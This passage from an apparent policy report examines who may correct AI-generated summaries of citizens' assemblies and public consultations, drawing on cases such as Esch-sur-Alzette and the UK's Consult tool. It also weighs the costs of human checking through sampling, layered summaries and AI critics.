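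To include groups, the researchers could ask each member for a private verdict on a summary, then have the group discuss it and reach a joint verdict. They could then count how often a group accepted a flawed summary that one of its members had privately rejected, and how often a member who had noticed an error persuaded the others. If explanations raised the share of flawed summaries that groups rejected from 40% to 50%, a study would need nearly 400 group verdicts on flawed summaries with the explanation, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each group of five judged eight flawed summaries, each version would need about 50 groups, or 250 people. In practice it would need more, because verdicts from the same group tend to be alike.

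The test should use a deliberation that has already finished, or keep its summaries separate from the official record, so that no planted error influences a real decision. Afterwards, the researchers should show participants which summaries contained planted errors. Otherwise, as the experiment with product reviews suggests, some people may keep an opinion they took from a false summary without knowing where it came from.

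## Who may overrule the summary, and by what procedure

Suppose one of the six members who raised disabled access notices that the summary leaves it out. Depending on the assembly's rules, she might be able to correct the text herself, or she might have to persuade a facilitator, a majority of the members or the city.

### Five rules for the parking summary

The table shows what the six would need to get disabled access into the record under each of five possible rules, if all 40 members vote and any five may attach a dissenting note.

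| Who may correct the summary | What the six need | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| The facilitator | To persuade one person | The facilitator |
| Any one member | Nothing more, since any of them can add the point | Any member who deletes it again |
| A majority | 15 more votes, to reach 21 | Any 20 members who vote against |
| A minority, through a dissenting note | Five signatures, which they have | Nobody, but the main text stays as it is |
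| The commissioner | To persuade the city | The city |

A facilitator can quickly correct plain mistakes, such as a misheard word. An omission is harder to correct because she has to judge whether the point was important enough to include, and the six cannot appeal if she decides it wasn't.

If any member can edit the text, one of the six can add the point, but one of the seven members who oppose reserved bays can remove it. A stricter rule that let any member block the whole summary would protect the six completely, but it would also stop many good summaries. If each of the 40 members independently had a 5% chance of objecting to a good summary, at least one would object 87% of the time.

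The six might well find the 15 more votes they need for a majority, since 27 of the other 34 members also wanted to keep reserved bays in the earlier vote. The seven opponents are in a weaker position, because if the summary left out their view, they would need 14 votes from people who disagree with them.

A dissenting note would protect both groups. Requiring at least seven signatures would exclude the six. If each note needed at least five signatures and each member could sign only one note, the council would receive at most eight notes. But readers may skip them, and an official who later condenses the document may drop them, so the rules should require the notes to stay with the summary.

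The commissioner may know things that members do not, such as which streets the city is about to rebuild. But a council that already wants to remove the parking has a reason to prefer the sentence without the condition. A correction by the commissioner or the facilitator is also not strictly an override, even if it gives the six what they want.

An assembly could combine these rules. The facilitator could correct mishearings, a majority could settle disputed wording, any five members could attach a note, and the commissioner could comment but not edit.

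### The consent vote in Esch

The citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette used a rule that fell between a majority vote and giving each member a veto. Anton and Thielen report that the assembly would withdraw a recommendation if more than 20% of members had a serious objection, which meant at least nine of its 40 members.

However, no more than 28 people voted on any recommendation. Since 20% of 28 is 5.6, six objections would have been enough if the organisers had based the threshold on the number of people voting. No recommendation received more than one serious objection.

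Minor concerns were more common. Of the 26 people who voted on creating neighbourhood centres, 11 registered one. The published tables give the number of concerns but not the reasons for them. A council that read "six minor concerns" beside a parking recommendation would not learn that they were about disabled access unless it also had a dissenting note.

City officials reviewed the 80 draft actions before the vote and judged 52 feasible as written, 7 feasible with adjustments, 15 unclear and 6 not feasible for the time being. Members could keep any of the actions, including those six.

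The vote did not prevent every mismatch between the final report's tables of votes and the paragraphs above them. In the section on safety, the paragraph recommends a survey of residents every two years, but members had voted for an annual meeting, with 24 in favour and one serious objection. The same section proposes working out the method for an audit that the table lists as dropped. Anton and Thielen do not explain these mismatches. They may come from the language model that the facilitation team used for drafting support, but an editor could equally have left in text from an earlier draft. Approving the complete report after the vote would have given members a chance to catch them.

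Accounts of who checked the AI's analysis during the assembly differ slightly. Chwalisz and colleagues describe 40 people deliberating in seven languages, each of whom received a "facilitator-reviewed summary" in their own language at the end of the day. The original account, in *Deliberation in Europe's Most Multilingual Country* (MacDonald-Nelson and Terry, 2026), describes members checking and editing the analysis alongside the facilitators. Members could therefore change the analysis, but neither account reports how many corrections they made or gives an example of one.

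Language also limited this power in practice. The facilitators first mixed languages within the small groups, but constant interpretation slowed the conversation and made some members hesitant to speak, so after the first session they grouped people by language. Members could then check the platform's analysis of their own conversation, but someone who spoke no French could not easily check its analysis of a French one.

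### Consultations in which officials make the corrections

People who respond to a public consultation usually never meet, so they have no assembly in which to vote. Officials make the corrections in Consult, the UK government's tool for analysing responses. According to the Incubator for AI, which built it, the tool proposes themes for each question and the policy team can add, edit or remove them. The tool then assigns the themes to individual responses.

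The first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. According to the Incubator for AI, four officials reviewed the proposed themes. They could ask to merge, split, add or rename themes, and an engineer updated the list based on their feedback. The officials liked the initial themes but found this stage demanding.

Six reviewers then checked which themes the tool had assigned to each response, and changed nothing in 60% of cases. The tool's average F1 score was 0.76 out of 1. This score falls when the tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one. For example, if the tool assigns themes A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the score for that response is 0.8.

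The tool was poor at detecting when a theme was missing from the list. Reviewers added the label "Other" to 14% of responses. Sometimes they had overlooked an existing theme or wanted to mark a negative response, but in other cases they had found a point that the list did not cover. The tool could also use this label, but it did so only 47 times, compared with 793 times for the reviewers.

Most of the missing themes had been on a longer list, which the tool condensed before the officials approved the themes. The theme of disabled access could disappear in the same way if the AI found it but left it out of the shorter list that the officials approved.

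Results were better in the later consultation on disability benefits, where the F1 score was 0.816 and reviewers found that 4.5% of responses raised a point outside the list. The tool was about equally accurate for people with and without a disability or health condition.

The Incubator for AI argues that the order of the themes matters more for policy than the exact counts. In the benefits consultation, reviewers' corrections moved the main themes by only half a place in the ranking on average. But this comparison left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question, so it would exclude a point raised by 400 out of 10,000 respondents.

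In *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that officials would soon use the AI tool Consult on major consultations without reading every response, though they would still review the themes and how the tool had sorted the responses. The Department for Transport also relies on human oversight for its own tool, which has analysed 200,000 responses in live pilots.

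None of these descriptions gives respondents a role in correcting the themes. In effect, the commissioner corrects the summary, and a disabled resident whose point is missing can only complain. A department could publish the draft list of themes and let respondents report omissions before it completes the analysis, but it would still have to decide who rules on those reports.

### Democracy in the loop

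An official who checks Consult's themes is a "human in the loop", a person who supervises an automated system and corrects its mistakes. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) argues that such supervision is not enough for a democratic process, because one person has to stand in for everyone the system affects and often has no power to question its purpose.

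Under a proposal called "democracy in the loop", a group of citizens with conflicting interests oversees the system. The group can challenge the system's outputs and the values behind its design, and can keep asking for changes as the work goes on. In the parking example, a single operator might check whether "broadly favour" matches the transcript. A group could also ask why the tool is instructed to look for common ground, and have those instructions changed.

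In 2024, Ohren and colleagues tried out the idea with about 70 people in the Digital Democracy Lab, a series of four EU-funded workshops.

| City | Participants | Who they were | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | About 30 | Mostly from policymaking bodies and civil society | 2.5 hours |
| Madrid | 12 | Adults aged 18 to 70, recruited through an NGO | 5 hours |
| Kraków | 16 | Economics students | 5 hours |
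| Dublin | 12 | People from technology and design | 2.5 hours |

Each group discussed how the EU could support workers fairly as AI changes the labour market. Participants could question a GPT-4-based chatbot that played an expert. It drew on ten academic papers, ten policy documents and ten news articles, and participants could see the list of sources and choose among them.

The group first had to agree on one question, which a facilitator typed into the chatbot, and everyone then read and criticised the answer together. Ohren and colleagues call such deliberate obstacles "meaningful frictions", because they slow people down and give them a reason to think.

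Agreeing on a question reportedly led participants to discuss what they most needed to know, instead of going straight to solutions. The answers came as policy papers in a flat, official tone, and participants pointed out omissions, contradictions and oversimplifications. Trust in the sources varied by city. The group in Kraków dismissed material from government agencies, while people in Madrid were wary of the news media.

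Many participants also found the system's labels for them polarising and too simple. A 30-question quiz had assigned each person one of eight labels, such as "technology skeptic" or "worker advocate", and the label influenced how the chatbot framed its answers.

The evidence comes from field notes and hour-long debriefs with the facilitators. Ohren and colleagues describe no comparison group, so readers cannot tell whether the shared questions made participants more critical or whether they would have criticised the chatbot anyway. Some of the researchers come from the organisation that helped design the workshops. The team concludes that participants met the obstacles with curiosity instead of frustration, but acknowledges that some of the technical faults were simply frustrating.

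The workshops are better evidence about shared criticism than about overruling a summary, because the chatbot answered questions about policy and did not summarise the group, and no public decision depended on its answers. Participants could also change only parts of the system. Ohren and colleagues accept that they could not open all of it to changes, and that whoever chooses the obstacles holds power.

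Sharing one question could also work against a minority. If the parking assembly has to agree on what to ask the AI, the six may never get to ask, "Which remarks about disabled access did you leave out?" The rules could reserve some questions for members who disagree with the majority.

### Zaghouani's procedure for challenges

Zaghouani's blueprint lets each participant challenge a clause without the group's permission. The participant submits the clause, their original contribution and an explanation of up to 100 words. The system offers two or three new wordings, and the participant can choose one. The platform should resolve each challenge within four hours and pass disputes it cannot settle to a human facilitator. It logs every step for later audit.

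The extra challenges for under-represented groups follow a formula:

challenges per person = 3 + 2 × (1 − the group's share of participants)

The six make up 15% of the assembly, so each would get 4.7 challenges. If the platform rounded this up to five, they could submit 30 between them, compared with 102 for the other 34 members.

Zaghouani illustrates the procedure with 200 people discussing urban transport, 12 of whom argue for disability access. A draft statement mentions "inclusive design" but leaves out their main demand, wheelchair-accessible vehicles. One of these 12 people challenges the clause and picks a new wording, and the system updates the statement without a facilitator. This is quick and helps the minority, but one person has changed a text that represents 200. The others get their say later, when a randomly chosen subset reviews the statement and the whole group votes on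 it.

A collective veto would be harder to use. Zaghouani suggests that it should need the support of 20% of active participants before the group reconsiders a text. That would be 40 people in the transport example and eight in the parking assembly, so neither the 12 nor the six could trigger it alone. But a facilitator could veto any text by recording a reason.

The six would still have no clause about disabled access that they could challenge, but other parts of the blueprint might help. The software would flag groups whose views the draft covers poorly, and every draft would have to include a minority criticism and a line naming an unresolved conflict.

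Nobody has tested the complete procedure. Zaghouani proposes an experiment with about 750 people that would compare it with human facilitation, AI mediation alone, and versions without the source links or without the challenges. This would show whether the right to challenge a text improves the result enough to justify the added complexity.

### What the law provides

EU law gives members some rights over records of what they said as individuals, but no general right to correct a summary of the group. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can have inaccurate personal data about themselves corrected. If a transcript names a member and misquotes her as saying "we can lose the bays", she could use this right. The right probably does not cover "Members broadly favour removing city-centre parking", which is not about any identifiable person. The platform in Esch did not identify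 speakers in its transcripts, which protects privacy but makes it harder for a member to show that a remark is hers and have it corrected.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision that seriously affects them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention summarising a deliberation, and a summary does not normally decide anything about an individual. Even where the right applies, it does not entitle anyone to a correction. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the organisation using the system appoints the overseer, who need not be one of the people affected.

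Organisations must also disclose when AI has generated a text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A facilitator's review could therefore remove the duty to tell readers that AI wrote the summary, without giving members any say over it. The EU has been revising the timetable for the high-risk rules, but new dates would not create a right to correct a summary.

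Official guidance on deliberation does not settle who may overrule an AI summary, or how. In 2020 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published good-practice principles for deliberative processes. The principles call on public authorities to respond publicly to participants' recommendations, but they are not binding and do not set out a right to correct an AI summary.

Members therefore depend mainly on the assembly's own rules and on the commissioner's agreement to follow them. Zaghouani recommends binding contract terms on how an institution may use the output, and advises against using the system where participants have no real influence over the outcome.

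### What a working override needs

Members need to see the summary while they can still change it. Zaghouani's four-hour target for answering a challenge is longer than either the Brussels or the Dublin workshop. An assembly that meets for one afternoon would need a faster procedure or a second meeting.

They also need access to the sources, including transcripts from other tables in a language they can read. Without them, the six could show that their own table discussed disabled access, but not whether any other table did.

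The assembly should settle who has authority before anyone knows which side a rule will favour. The rules should state who may propose a change, how many votes it needs, whether absent members count towards the threshold and who approves the final document. They should also bind the commissioner, because a vote to restore the reserved bays achieves little if an official can delete them before the council meets.

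A record of changes should contain the old wording, the new wording, the reason and the result of any vote. It should also include rejected requests, so that the six can prove they asked for a change. In Esch, such a record would have shown whether members corrected the AI's analysis and how the survey got into the final text.

Finally, members need a way to finish without AI. If rejecting the AI's draft leaves them with nothing to send to the council, they may accept a bad one. Members in Esch could have fallen back on their worksheets, cards and plenary presentations, which Anton and Thielen describe as the primary source of the recommendations. The parking assembly could keep similar notes and appoint two members to write a short summary from them if the others reject the AI's version. If they run out of time, they could send the council the notes themselves, including the six members'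 cards about disabled access.

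## How much work to give the AI, and what control costs

An assembly that sorts its own notes and writes its own summary keeps full control of the text, but this takes many hours. Giving some of the work to an AI saves time, but members then have to check the AI's judgements. The table orders five uses of AI by how much judgement members hand over.

| Use of AI | What the AI decides | What members can still check | What the group loses if nobody checks |
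|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Which words someone said | Their own remarks, from memory or a recording | "Can't lose the bays" may stay in the record as "can lose the bays" |
| Translation | Which words mean the same in another language | Both versions, but only if they know both languages | Members may argue against something nobody said |
| First-draft themes | Which remarks belong together and which deserve a mention | Whether their own points appear, and under which heading | Disabled access may disappear into "access to shops" |
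| Group statements | What the whole group could accept | Whether they would vote for the text, but not easily why it beat other drafts | The council may receive a position that most members like less than another |
| AI delegates | What an absent person thinks | What their own delegate wrote, if they look | The record may contain opinions that nobody holds |

Simplifying official language is a form of translation that requires more judgement. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, an EU-funded project that rewrites texts for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. In documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations, 92% to 96% of sentences needed simplifying, so doing this could greatly improve access. But if a model simplified "remove the parking except for reserved bays" to "remove the parking", the readers who depend on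 the simple version would be the least able to check it against the original.

### Skills that members may lose

An assembly that gives work to an AI can lose skills as well as accuracy. Chwalisz and colleagues argue that deliberation trains people in skills such as reasoning, listening and working through disagreement, and that using AI should leave them better at these. They use the scientist David Krakauer's distinction between complementary and competitive tools. A complementary tool builds a skill that people keep without the tool. For example, people who learn arithmetic on an abacus can later do it without one. A competitive tool does the work for people, and their skill fades.

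Chwalisz and colleagues see almost no harm in using AI for transcription, translation and captioning, because these take away no practice in deliberating. Having AI draft a summary does take some away, but this may be acceptable if members get the draft back to question and revise. The loss is too great when AI replaces members in making sense of the discussion, running it, or meeting other people. They therefore reject AI delegates, and they doubt that using the Habermas Machine counts as deliberation, since its users never talk to one another.

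There is still limited evidence that using AI weakens people's skills. Chwalisz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people used AI for ten minutes on maths and reading tasks and then did worse without it, but they acknowledge that researchers have tested few deliberation tools this way. They also accept that a tool can replace one skill and open up another, as a calculator does in mathematics.

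The objection also depends on who would otherwise do the work. Members of an assembly lose practice at sorting their ideas if a model does it for them. In a written consultation, officials usually do the sorting, so respondents lose no practice when a model does it instead.

### The cost of reading everything

Suppose 1,000 people each write 120 words. One person reading 240 words a minute would need eight hours and 20 minutes to read all 120,000 words, before comparing any of them with the summary. If the same people sit at 100 tables of ten, each person can read their own table's 1,200 words in five minutes.

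Dividing people into tables increases the total work. A thousand people reading for five minutes each spend about 83 hours, ten times as long as the single reader. But they finish in five minutes, and ten people see each contribution, including its author. People at one table still cannot tell whether the final text treats the other 99 fairly.

Speech takes longer to check. At 150 words a minute, six hours of talk at one table comes to 54,000 words, which takes nearly four hours to read. Members who want to check a spoken record on the day have to do it in short stages, as they did in Esch, or check only part of it.

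### Checking a sample

A random sample can show whether a long report contains faulty claims. If 5% of the claims are faulty, each claim the checker picks has a 95% chance of being sound, and the chance that all of *n* claims are sound is 0.95ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty claim, she needs to bring this figure down to 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

She therefore has to check 59 claims. If all 59 are sound, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the claims in the report are faulty. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% are faulty, she would have to check 299. These numbers assume that she recognises every faulty claim she reads. If she misses half of them, she has to check 119 claims instead of 59.

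Checking a summary's claims does not reveal what it left out. To find omissions, a reviewer has to sample the contributions and look for each one in the summary. Reading 59 contributions of 120 words takes about half an hour, and if the summary has left out one contribution in 20, she will probably find an example. But if only six of the 1,000 people mentioned disabled access, her sample has about a 31% chance of including any of them.

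### Summarising in layers

Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose merging statements in layers, from 100 tables to ten clusters to one text. The proposal is untested, but it would make checking much less work. People need the layers because they cannot easily tell whether a model given 1,000 opinions invented some. The layers are becoming less necessary for the model, since the amount of text a leading model can take in at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. AI safety researchers call the problem of checking work like this scalable oversight, and one of their remedies is to split a task into parts that a person can check.

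If each statement has 126 words, the Habermas Machine's average, one person could read all 100 table statements, the ten cluster statements and the final text in just under an hour. She would rely on the members of each table to check that table's statement.

The disadvantage is that a point can drop out at any of the three layers. If each layer has a 90% chance of keeping a point, the chance that the point reaches the final text is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. To raise this to 90%, each layer would have to keep the point about 96.5% of the time.

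Layering is more likely to lose a point that only one table raised than a point that several tables raised. If three tables in three different clusters mention disabled access, and each chance of losing it is independent, at least one of the cluster statements will include it 99% of the time, and the final text will include it 89% of the time.

As a safeguard, each table could attach one sentence that passes through every layer unchanged. The council could read a hundred 20-word sentences in about eight minutes.

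### Using AI to check AI

A second model can help by criticising the summary. It might write, "The summary does not mention disabled access", and a person would then decide whether it is right. Such criticisms could reveal omissions, which provenance links cannot do, and ten of them are much quicker to read than a transcript. Tessler, Evans and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and others in which AI assistance helped people find more flaws in text summaries. However, a critic that finds nothing wrong may falsely reassure people, as two matching AI verdicts did in the used-car experiment.

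Research on fact-checking suggests that the form of AI help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote among the people was right 80.6% of the time. They also ran the AI 50 times on each sentence to measure how consistent its verdicts were. On the 280 sentences where it was least consistent, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

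Using people's verdicts for only those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also saw search results and quotations that the AI had found. When they saw the AI's verdict and confidence as well, they relied on the AI too much. The benefit of showing evidence disappeared as people gained practice.

A facilitator with little time could borrow this method and start by checking the claims on which repeated runs of the model differ. In the experiment, people had to review only about 15% of the sentences. But the method would not find a point that the model left out of every run.

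The gain is hard to reproduce on other tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people answered 3,957 questions on subjects such as bias, factual accuracy and unsafe actions by AI agents. Working without help, groups of three were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks and methods for choosing between the human and AI answers. On average, even the best selection rule for each combination scored 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources alone.

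AI assistance was also associated with fewer corrections of the AI's errors. On questions the AI got wrong, groups without help were right 36.7% of the time, while groups that saw up to three possible answers from the AI, each with a short reason, were right 20.6% of the time. The researchers caution that these comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not have caused the whole difference. Neither study used summaries of deliberations, where people may also disagree about what counts as an error.

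### The argument over scale

Supporters of AI mediation want deliberation to include far more people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues cite the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Patients, experts and advocates helped rewrite them through a widely praised public consultation, but the process took 20 years. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma in which mass participation, political equality and careful deliberation are hard to achieve together. Elections offer participation and equality, while citizens' assemblies offer equality and deliberation. In Esch, only about 40 of the 551 residents who registered got a place.

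For the roughly 500 who did not, the alternative to AI mediation may be no deliberation at all. This is the strongest reason to accept a process that teaches people less than an assembly would. Enríquez and colleagues argue similarly that face-to-face meetings are the gold standard but cannot include most citizens.

They are more cautious about what the AI should produce. They distinguish between AI that finds agreement among positions people have written and AI that writes a consensus statement, which risks replacing deliberation. By this test, a Polis map would be safer than a statement from the Habermas Machine. Their safeguards include having people validate AI-written content, offering several options instead of one, and making AI help optional.

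Enríquez and colleagues say that each additional participant requires more computation, not more human work. This is true of producing a summary, but their own safeguard, human validation, takes people's time. A large deliberation can be well checked without much work from the organisers only if participants do much of the checking themselves.

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* describes a way to involve many people without AI-written conclusions. More than 30,000 people used the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform between 2018 and 2025, usually in groups of 8 to 15 without a human moderator. The software queues speakers and prompts quiet members, sometimes with a prepared argument that the group has barely discussed. If it detects possibly abusive language, it polls the other members and alerts a human supervisor, who decides whether to step in.

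The platform's operators are most careful where AI could affect a conversation irreversibly. This partly explains why they are stricter about live discussion, where a moderator cannot undo an interruption that silenced someone, than about later analysis, where an analyst can rerun a summary. But rerunning it only helps if someone notices the mistake before the council votes.

Chwalisz and colleagues classify automated moderation as competitive when it replaces a facilitator, because people then get less practice guiding a discussion. The platform's operators believe having no moderator encourages a group to take charge of its own conversation. They cite a Finnish trial in which opinions shifted by similar amounts on the platform, in a video call with a human moderator, and in a moderated in-person meeting. This is good evidence that the software can support a discussion that changes minds,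 but opinion shifts do not measure how much people learned in each format.

### Whether people would take part

AI can widen access only if people are willing to join. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025, using quotas to match the adult population. Each person read descriptions of six deliberation tasks, drawn at random from a list of 12, with three done by AI and three by humans. After each description, they said how interested they would be in taking part and answered questions about the quality of the process, such as whether it would be fair.

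When AI did the task, interest was 0.30 points lower and rated quality was 0.29 points lower. These effects are modest, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. People disliked AI summarising content, structuring arguments and aggregating opinions, which researchers often consider its most promising uses. But they rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking.

People who saw large benefits or few risks in AI showed little or no such reluctance. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch therefore warn of a new divide in participation. If people who distrust AI stay away, their views will be missing from the discussion, and checking the summary will not restore them. An organiser could balance the panel by attitude to AI as well as by age and gender, but only if enough sceptics register.

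The survey asked about hypothetical events, and people who have tried such a system may feel differently. It also compared AI with human facilitators, without testing whether being able to overrule the AI changes people's views. Researchers could repeat the survey with a description of a binding override to see whether that makes sceptics more willing to join.

### Whether more help means less control

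Some designs give members both more help from AI and more control. In Esch, for example, translated summaries gave members a common starting point that they could discuss and revise. Without translation, some would have known little about what the other tables had said.

Chwalisz and colleagues describe another example from Japan, where assembly members have used Cartographer after listening to an expert. Each member first answers the tool's questions about what they think and what they do not yet understand. The members at the table then review everyone's answers on a large screen before talking. This gives quieter members a better chance of influencing the discussion, although the tool's choice of questions could still steer them.

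On the Stanford platform, members can write questions for a panel of experts, rank them and suggest improvements to one another's wording. Software then reduces the questions from all the groups to a short list within minutes. Organisers can have the software either select questions members wrote or generate new ones that combine several. Selecting members' own questions saves much of the work that generating new ones would save, and it keeps the wording members agreed on.

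However, people often don't use the controls they have. Only about 9% of Habermolt users with a hosted delegate had ever revised an opinion. Shi and colleagues found something similar when they showed people several possible answers in random order. When the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a dataset about deception and 16% in one about values, which is worse than choosing at random.

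The same study also tested assistance that divided each task into parts and left the uncertain ones for the person. On questions about different cultures, the AI filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of giving their own. A deliberation tool could have the same problem if it asked members for help only when the model was uncertain.

More controls will not help if nobody uses them, so organisers may do better to set aside time for one simple check. The Digital Democracy Lab's workshops, for example, included scheduled pauses for joint criticism. The parking assembly could give everyone ten minutes to look for their own points in the draft list of themes before the AI writes the summary. This would take the 40 members less than seven hours combined, and the six would have a good chance of noticing that disabled access was missing. An optional comment form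 would take less time, but would work only if one of the six thought to open it.
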